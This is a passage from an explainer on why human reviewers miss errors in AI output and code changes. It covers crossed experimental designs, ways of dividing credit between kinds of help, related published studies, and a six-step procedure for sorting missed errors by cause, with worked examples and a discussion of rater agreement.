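| Documentation | 50% | 80% |

Documentation alone adds 20 points and the trace alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, reviewers with both would find the error 60% of the time. They find it 80% of the time, and the extra 20 points are the interaction:

80 − 50 − 40 + 30 = 20

Some reviewers evidently need both the fact and the steps to use either. An experiment with only three of the groups would not reveal this. The statistician R. A. Fisher made the same point when he argued for crossed designs, which he called factorial experiments. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts his view that researchers can estimate an interaction only by testing one treatment both with and without the other.

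#### How much is due to missing knowledge?

Together, the two kinds of help raise detection by 50 points, from 30% to 80%. How much of that gain belongs to documentation depends on which kind of help comes first:

| Order | Gain from documentation | Gain from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation first | 20 (from 30% to 50%) | 30 (from 50% to 80%) |
| Trace first | 40 (from 40% to 80%) | 10 (from 30% to 40%) |
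| Average | 30 | 20 |

Documentation therefore accounts for 40% or 80% of the improvement, depending on which kind of help is counted first, or 60% if the two orders are averaged. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is a standard way to divide a joint gain. It treats both kinds of help alike, and the parts add up to the full gain of 50. But it is only a rule for dividing credit, so it doesn't mean that 30 of every 100 reviewers lacked only a fact.

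The four detection rates don't even determine how many reviewers needed each kind of help. Assume that help never makes anyone miss an error they would otherwise have found. Then at least two different populations of 100 reviewers would produce exactly the same results:

| What the reviewer needs to find the error | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 30 | 30 |
| Documentation, and the trace would not be enough | 20 | 10 |
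| The trace, and documentation would not be enough | 10 | 0 |
| Either one | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 30 |
| More than these two kinds of help | 20 | 20 |

In population A, 20 people find the error with documentation but not with the trace, compared with 10 in population B. The interaction is the number of people who need both minus the number who could use either one alone. It is 20 in each population (20 − 0 in A and 30 − 10 in B). The experiment measures this difference but not the two numbers being subtracted.

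A statement such as "60% of misses are due to missing knowledge" can therefore be ill-defined, even with perfect data. It has a clear meaning if every reviewer needs exactly one kind of help. If many need both, the percentages depend on how the researchers count those reviewers. Reporting all four detection rates avoids the problem.

### What can go wrong

Researchers have to know which errors the code contains. Braz and colleagues asked two senior developers to check that their code had no problems beyond the planned ones. Planting several errors in the same code makes the count larger, but finding one error may make a reviewer more likely to miss another. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews decades of evidence for this effect in image searches. After finding one target, people may stop too early, look for more of the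 same kind, or have less attention and working memory left. In code, such a miss would be partly caused by finding the other bug.

Help meant for one step often helps with another too. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI proposed a route through a maze, and one form of explanation highlighted where the route crossed a wall. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake more obvious. That explanation was both a trace and a pointer to the error. In the four-group experiment, researchers could control for this overlap by telling everyone which lines to look at, including the group with no other help, but they would then need a separate experiment to measure inspection misses. They could also supply documentation for every function in the program, so that the documentation doesn't point to the error.

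Reviewers who are given help need time to read it, and they may notice the error because they spend longer on the task. Giving the group without help irrelevant documentation of the same length would keep the amount of reading similar, though it might tire or distract them.

Reviewers also learn during an experiment. In Jain and colleagues' study, crowd workers' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last waves. If every reviewer worked without help first and with help later, improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the help. Researchers should vary the order of the two conditions, and no reviewer should see the same error twice unless the second look is part of the design.

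Participants in online studies may secretly use AI, as some of the freelancers studied by Ivory and colleagues apparently did, so a group meant to work unaided may include people with AI help. Suppose one person in five in every group pastes the code into a chatbot and finds the error 80% of the time. The four detection rates become 40%, 56%, 48% and 80%, and the interaction shrinks from 20 points to 16. Testing people in person or recording their screens would reduce this problem.

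The largest obstacle is probably recruiting enough participants. With 100 reviewers in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point interaction runs from about 2 to 38 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 170 reviewers per group, or 680 in total, if each reviews one error. Detecting documentation's average effect of 30 points would take only about 75 people. Ivory and colleagues studied 37 freelancers, too few even for some simpler comparisons according to their own power analysis. Having each person review several errors reduces the number needed but brings back the problem of learning.

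### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to have tested help with facts and help with tracing, separately and together, on people looking for errors in AI output. Two experiments have tested similar kinds of help this way, and both found that one kind made the other less useful.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that people had written from Wikipedia, half of them false. The researchers gave workers no help, ten passages from Wikipedia, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict, or both passages and explanation. (A fifth group saw arguments for both sides.)

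| Help | Accuracy when the explanation's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was right, the interaction was −18 points (87 − 79 − 87 + 61). The passages added 18 points on their own but nothing when workers also had the explanation. One reason may be that the explanation included the answer, so workers could copy it without following any steps. A trace that doesn't give a verdict would avoid this. Workers also took about 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 1.0 with an explanation and 2.7 with both, so the groups differed in time spent as well as in the help they received. With only 16 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise.

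*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used AI output and a fully crossed design. Its 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of ChatGPT's answers, some of which were wrong. Each answer came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants gave the right answer 21.8% of the time with neither, 17.2% with only an explanation, 31.8% with only sources and 23.1% with both. Sources added 10 points without an explanation and about 6 with one, an interaction of roughly −4 points.

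This experiment doesn't separate knowledge misses from tracing misses, because the explanations supported the wrong answer instead of revealing the error. A few revealed it by accident. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right more often when an explanation contradicted itself in this way.

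The sources were also a weak test of missing knowledge, because participants usually didn't open them. When the answer was wrong, participants clicked at least one link only 28% of the time without an explanation and 22% with one. To test whether missing knowledge caused a miss, an experiment would have to put the relevant sentence on the screen, or test afterwards whether the reviewer had learned it.

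## How should a collection of missed errors be sorted by cause?

A team with a list of bugs its reviewers missed can identify some of the causes from the output, the reviewers' comments and, if there is one, a log of the files each reviewer opened. The team usually can't run an experiment on these misses, because the reviews are over and the reviewers now know what they overlooked.

### What is wrong with the output, and what went wrong in the review

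Lists of missed errors often record only what was wrong with the code. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* sorted its 187 bugs this way. About half were semantic, meaning the code didn't do what the requirements or the programmer intended. Another 15.5% were build problems, and security flaws and API mistakes accounted for four bugs (2.1%) each. These figures can help a team decide what to test, but they don't explain why reviewers missed the bugs. For example, reviewers may have missed the four API mistakes for reasons other than a lack of knowledge.

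Security flaws show the difference clearly. Suppose a shop's website uses this function to let customers download invoices:

```
def download(request):
    require_login(request)
    invoice = load_invoice(request.invoice_id)
    return invoice.pdf
```

Nothing checks whether the invoice belongs to the person who asked for it, so any customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number in the link. Four reviewers could approve this code for four different reasons:

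| What the reviewer did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Read the new page design and never opened this file | Inspection |
| Believed that `load_invoice`, a library function, returns only the user's own invoices | Knowledge |
| Knew that it returns any invoice and that users can edit the link, but didn't connect the two | Tracing |
| Saw the gap and assumed that another service checks ownership | Reporting |

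Some lists that seem to give causes only describe the misses again. Kim and Mansfield sorted 1,269 errors that radiologists had discussed at a US Army medical centre. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports that they attributed 3% to lack of knowledge, so lack of knowledge looks unimportant. Their largest category, at 42%, was "under-reading", which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* explains as a visible abnormality that the radiologist did not report. This label gives no cause, so lack of knowledge may also have caused some of the 42%.

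### A procedure

An analyst can work through each miss in six steps:

1. Confirm that the output really contains the error.
2. Write the shortest demonstration of it, such as an input with its wrong result, or two passages that can't both be true.
3. List the facts that the demonstration relies on, and the lines, passages or steps it uses.
4. Find out what the evaluator looked at and knew at the time.
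5. Mark each of the four causes "yes", "no" or "unclear", allowing more than one "yes".
6. If no cause earns a "yes", label the miss "undetermined".

The first step matters because the list may include answers that aren't errors. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) used an AI model to sort other models' answers to translated maths problems that had been marked wrong. In one problem, the English text says a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the reference answer is 89% (801 out of 900). The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots, which removes 702 puppies from the count and makes the answer 11% (99 out of 900). Models that answered 11% had solved the translated problem correctly, but the sorting model classified most of these answers as cases where the answering model had noticed a detail and then dropped it.

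The demonstration should be short because a long one can make any bug look like a tracing problem. If it needs no facts beyond what is on the evaluator's screen, the analyst can usually rule out a knowledge miss, and if it uses a single line and a single step, a tracing miss is unlikely. The analyst should also record how many places are involved. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, AI reviewers found 69.6% of flaws involving one file and 38.5% of those involving five or more.

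Evidence for the fourth step is often limited. The same study had full logs for 779 misses, and the AI reviewer had never opened a relevant file in only 1.5% of them. That figure is weak evidence of how well the reviewers searched, because the list of changes they started from almost always included such a file. In 67.5% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. A similar comment from a person would show that they had opened the file, but not why they missed the flaw.

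An evaluator's earlier work can be evidence of what they knew. A reviewer probably understood a function if they used it correctly last month, but probably didn't if they made the same mistake in their own code.

Reporting misses are the hardest to document, since the evaluator wrote nothing. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) offers indirect evidence of why an evaluator might stay silent. It examined security defects that reviewers in two open-source communities had pointed out but developers had left unfixed. In 44 of the 97 cases with a clear reason, someone thought the defect was not worth fixing at the time, and in 33 the developer and reviewer disagreed. The reviewers had reported these defects, so they were not misses, but a reviewer who privately decides that a defect isn't worth fixing may never mention it.

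The fifth step allows several causes because one can produce another. In *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of AI tools that match patients to clinical trials, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out that several studies count "incorrect reasoning" and "lack of knowledge" as separate errors, although the second often leads to the first. To avoid counting the same problem twice, the analyst should mark tracing "yes" only if the evaluator would probably have gone wrong even if they had known the missing fact.

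### Four misses, sorted

The following misses are invented, but each resembles an ordinary one.

**A file name.** A program removes the ending from a file name:

```
name = filename.rstrip(".txt")
```

Python's `rstrip` treats ".txt" as a set of characters and removes any of them from the end, so `report.txt` becomes `repor`. One line of code and this fact are enough to demonstrate the error. This is a knowledge miss, because the reviewer had written "good, this drops the extension" beside the line and had made the same mistake in their own code a month earlier. The team's test didn't catch the error because it used `summary.txt`, which correctly becomes `summary`.

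Suppose a new function lets a manager remove someone from a shared folder's list of members. A function in another file decides who can open the folder, but it uses a copy of the list that refreshes once an hour. If the copy refreshes at 10:00 and the manager removes Ana at 10:05, she can still open the folder at 10:10. Demonstrating the error requires code from both files but no outside facts. The reviewer had opened both files and asked for a clearer name for the refresh setting. After the bug report, they wrote that they had known about the refresh but "never put the two together". The analyst marks tracing "yes" and both knowledge and reporting "no", but leaves inspection "unclear" because the reviewer may never have asked whether a removal takes effect at once.

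A chatbot's essay says that Henry Kissinger and Le Duc Tho both accepted the 1973 Nobel Peace Prize. In fact, Le Duc Tho declined it. Showing the error takes one sentence from the essay and one outside fact. The rater had instructions to look up every award, but the browser log contains no searches. The rater later said they hadn't known that Le Duc Tho declined. The analyst marks "yes" for both knowledge and inspection, because either knowing the fact or searching for it would have been enough to catch the error.

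A long answer about renting a flat says in its second paragraph that anyone who has lived there for over a year gets two months' notice, but in its seventh it tells a tenant of three years to expect one month. The rater marked the answer "fully accurate", and no other record exists. The analyst can rule out a knowledge miss, because the two passages are enough to show the error. But the rater may have skipped a paragraph, forgotten the first figure by the time they reached the second, or noticed the conflict and thought it too small to mention.

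| Miss | Inspection | Knowledge | Tracing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shared folder | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Prize | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notice period (undetermined) | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |

### What project records can show

Records from real projects rarely contain this much about the reviewer. In their comparison of Chromium OS reviews that caught or missed a security defect, Paul and colleagues found large differences between kinds of flaw:

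| Flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function, such as `strcpy` | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (parts of a program interfering with each other) | 73 | 10 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Their explanation is that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can see in a few lines, and to miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program. This is what one would expect of tracing misses. A reviewer needs only one well-known fact to recognise `strcpy`, but may have to follow a resource through several functions to find that the program uses it after releasing it. The reviewer may not have opened those functions, or may not have known which part of the program was responsible for releasing the resource.

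How the researchers collected the reviews also explains part of the contrast. To find defects that reviewers had caught, they searched the comments for 105 keywords, including "strcpy", "race" and "overflow", then checked the matches by hand. This search would miss a comment such as "is this object still valid here?", which contains none of the keywords. To find missed defects, they started from 239 security bugs that the project had later fixed and traced them back to the changes that introduced them. This method would leave out a dangerous function that never led to a bug report.

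The counts understate the detection rate if the keyword search missed flaws that reviewers caught. In the last row, 3 of 65 flaws are recorded as caught, or 5%. If the search found only one in ten of the caught flaws, reviewers would have caught 30 and missed 62, a rate of 33%.

The study's statistical model doesn't separate the causes of misses. The number of directories in a change was the best predictor of whether reviewers missed its defect, but reviewers of a change spread over many directories could miss a defect either because they skipped some of the code or because they failed to connect its parts. Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it, whereas those who had done more reviews overall were less likely to. Knowing the particular code may help more than general practice does, or people may take more care with files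 they feel responsible for.

The researchers could have applied the six steps to the missed cases if they'd had a log of what each reviewer opened and some evidence of what the reviewer knew. Without these, the records suggest which causes to investigate but can't establish the cause of any one miss.

### Would another analyst agree?

Two analysts should label the misses separately and then compare their labels. Their percentage agreement can be misleading if one label is very common. Suppose each marks inspection "yes" for 80 of 100 misses, and they give the same label to 72. If they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 68. Both would have said "yes" for 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and "no" for 4 (0.2 × 0.2).

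Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.72 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.125

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these analysts' 72% agreement is little better than chance. Because a miss can have several causes, they need to calculate kappa for each cause separately.

Raters can agree that an error exists and still disagree about its cause. In Paul and colleagues' study, two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.94 on whether a review had flagged a real security defect, but they weren't judging why defects were missed. Beesetty measured agreement on both correctness and cause for models' maths answers. Native speakers of eleven languages and the AI model that did the sorting agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932). Their kappa was only 0.093 on whether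 a wrong answer came from noticing a detail and then dropping it. They gave the same label 50.7% of the time, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance.

People can still label causes with some consistency. A second group of native speakers judged the same wrong answers, and on the 121 where both groups gave a definite label, their kappa was 0.659. When Beesetty gave the AI model the instructions written for people, its kappa with the second group rose to 0.636, so most of the trouble came from the model's original instructions. Those used a broader definition, gave no example, and told the model to look for evidence of every type of failure. Even so, the two groups of people disagreed on about one answer in six. Both groups had also seen the same example, which may have made their labels more alike.

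Concrete categories help raters sort errors consistently. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, studied AI models that judge whether a phone-operating agent has completed its task. They sorted the judges' mistakes into seven categories, such as relying too much on the last screenshot, and two raters agreed on 29 of 30 cases (kappa 0.957). The raters had the advantage of reading the judges' written reasoning, whereas a person who approves a code change often writes nothing. Some categories, such as overlooking a condition in the task, describe what the judge missed but not why.

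Discussion also helps analysts agree. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two people sorting AI models' failures began with 71.4% agreement on one set of 21 cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement reached 88.2% on one labelling task and 83.3% on another. Analysts should then test their agreement on misses they haven't discussed, since otherwise they may only be remembering what they decided together.

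### Hindsight

An analyst who knows where the error is will tend to think the evaluator should have seen it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a study of mammograms taken before women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists who reread the images without knowing about the later diagnosis identified signs of cancer in 41% of them, compared with 75% when they knew. For about a third of the images, the signs were apparently clear only to someone who knew the outcome.

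Hindsight also affects judgements about causes. Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked physicians to look for errors of thinking, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians disagreed on which errors were present, and they reported twice as many when the outcome implied the diagnosis was wrong.

In code review, hindsight probably makes analysts more likely to blame a miss on a failure to inspect the code. Once someone has pointed out that `rstrip` removes too much, the line looks obviously wrong, and the analyst may conclude that the reviewer can't have read it. Two precautions should reduce this bias. The analyst can write the list of facts and places before looking at anything about the reviewer. Someone who hasn't heard about the bug can also review the same change. If they read the line and miss the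 bug too, carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation for the first miss.

### Adding up the labels

If analysts give each miss only one cause, the totals can depend on which cause they check for first. In Beesetty's study, 50.1% of the wrong answers fitted more than one category. The share assigned to the noticed-and-dropped category ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending only on the order in which the procedure tested the categories. A team should therefore report the share of misses that fit each cause, even though the shares may add up to more than 100%.

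The totals should also include the unclear cases. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* lacked the information to classify 51 of its 224 buggy pull requests by kind of bug, which is easier to establish than the cause of a miss. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* found no clear reason for 64 of its 161 unfixed defects and left them out of its percentages. It reports that people thought the defect was not worth fixing in 45% of the remaining cases (44 of 97). With the 64 included, the share could be anywhere from 27%, if none of them had that reason, to 67%, if all of them did.
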